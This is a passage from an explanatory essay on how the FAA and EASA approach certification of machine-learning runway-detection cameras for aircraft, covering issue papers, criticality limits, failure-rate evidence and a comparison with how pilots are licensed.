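When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the FAA settle it through an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way to show compliance. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes this as building from concrete examples instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned to issue a policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early.

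Collins Aerospace has completed such a process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which advises pilots on the best altitude. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

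This is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it doesn't involve the hardest problems of a runway camera. The original algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any test input, while a runway camera has no such reference. A poor choice of cruise level also mostly wastes fuel, and the crew has time to notice it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each model. The right-hand column applies them to the runway detector:

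| Characteristic | For a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely predicted corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What it outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | How large its errors will be on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How good each calculated position is, as a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | How far a corner moves when the image changes slightly |
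| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The list defines unintended behaviour by where the input lies. A misplaced runway threshold on an ordinary daylight approach therefore counts as an error in the detector's intended behaviour, and the requirements on precision and expected error have to cover it. Completeness is feasible for a network with a few numerical inputs, but for camera images it would mean covering the billions of cells in the broad domain.

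EASA and the FAA differ more in method than in what they would accept today. EASA writes general objectives first and publishes a limit on criticality. The FAA decides case by case and has published no such limit, but its roadmap leads applicants to start with low-criticality systems. The FAA's level A runway alignment study examined a hypothetical system and did not approve one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

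Because the FAA and EASA use different methods, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to recognise each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects. In June 2026, the agencies announced regular leadership reviews that will track certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

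### What a limit on criticality permits

The same runway detector can be inside or outside EASA's limit depending on what the aircraft does with its output. The grades below are illustrative, since a real safety assessment would depend on the aircraft and its procedures:

| Use of the detector | Likely worst failure | Level | Within the 2024 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the runway on a display while the pilot lands by eye | Minor | D | Yes |
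| Warns the crew when the camera and the ILS disagree | Minor or major | D or C | Yes |
| Guides a pilot through cloud, with satellite position as a check | Major or hazardous | C or B | Only if major |
| Steers an automatic landing with no independent check | Catastrophic | A | No |

The limit applies to the consequences of a failure, not to the range of operating conditions. A detector that only highlights runways could be approved for night, rain and snow at thousands of airports, provided the data for those conditions satisfy the regulator at that level. At level D, the reference failure rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour, which 3,000 approaches without a failure would support. A test programme could fly that many approaches even in a fairly rare condition.

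Even a display that only advises can cause harm, because a pilot who has seen it highlight the right runway many times may stop checking it and miss its next error. The minor grade depends on the pilot continuing to check. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA similarly warns that people may over-trust a system and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If crews come to depend on the display at night, the safety assessment should give its failures a higher grade, which may put the system outside the limit.

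### The comparison with pilots

No regulator requires pilots to complete 30 million failure-free approaches before licensing them, even though they land at night, in rain and at airports they have never seen. An airline captain generally needs about 1,500 hours of flight time. If a pilot flew one approach per hour without a failure, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate was likely below about one in 500. On this view, a learned system faces a much stricter test than the pilots whose vision it would assist or replace.

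Neither the FAA nor EASA accepts pilot licensing as a model for certifying equipment. One FAA principle is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool whose designers remain accountable. EASA writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that people must remain the sole decision-makers. The association has an obvious interest in that outcome, but its position on certification matches the agencies'.

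The comparison depends mainly on how far a test result applies to untested conditions. An examiner watches a pilot fly a few approaches and infers that the pilot can handle many others. This works because people who can land on one runway by day usually recognise another, and they train separately for conditions where that ability isn't enough, such as cloud. The same inference is unsafe for a network. In Chigot and colleagues' experiments, the detector trained on daylight images scored poorly at night.

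Pilots also have a long collective record. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and each new pilot sees and learns in much the same way as earlier ones, so a regulator has strong grounds for confidence before the examination begins. A newly trained network has no comparable population of predecessors, and a small change in its training data can alter its errors. The airlines' record comes from whole crews using landing aids and procedures, so it is weaker evidence of how reliably a pilot could find a runway by eyesight alone.

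The European Cockpit Association adds that people can anticipate situations, while an AI system at the limit of its domain may stop producing output or produce made-up output without warning. The Daedalean network's overconfidence on unseen runways supports part of this claim, whereas a pilot who can't make out the runway usually knows it and goes around.

Human errors are not independent either, because two pilots can make the same mistake. In July 2017, both pilots of an Air Canada A320 landing at San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for their runway and descended low over waiting airliners before climbing away. A second pilot looking at the same lights is therefore a weaker check than one whose errors are independent.

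Errors shared across a fleet are a stronger reason to treat pilots and networks differently. Suppose pilots misread a threshold on one landing in 10,000 at every airport. A network used by the whole fleet misreads it at only one airport in 1,000, but does so whenever the sun is low, on 2% of landings there. If all the airports are equally busy, the network's average error rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, one-fifth of the pilots' rate. Yet at an affected airport with 20,000 landings a year, the network makes the same error 400 times a year. Such an error is also easier to find and remove. Once the operator notices it, a single instruction can stop the whole fleet from using the camera on that runway, whereas retraining thousands of pilots takes far longer.

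Pilots are a reasonable safety benchmark for a camera where they now land by eye, but their licensing test is poor evidence that a camera meets that benchmark. The limits on new pilots carry over better. A new pilot may not fly in cloud without a further rating, and a new airline pilot flies beside a captain. EASA's limit and the FAA's incremental approach similarly start learned systems in roles where someone else can catch their mistakes. Pilots move on after further training and another check, but neither agency has yet published what evidence would justify moving a learned landing function from level C to level B.
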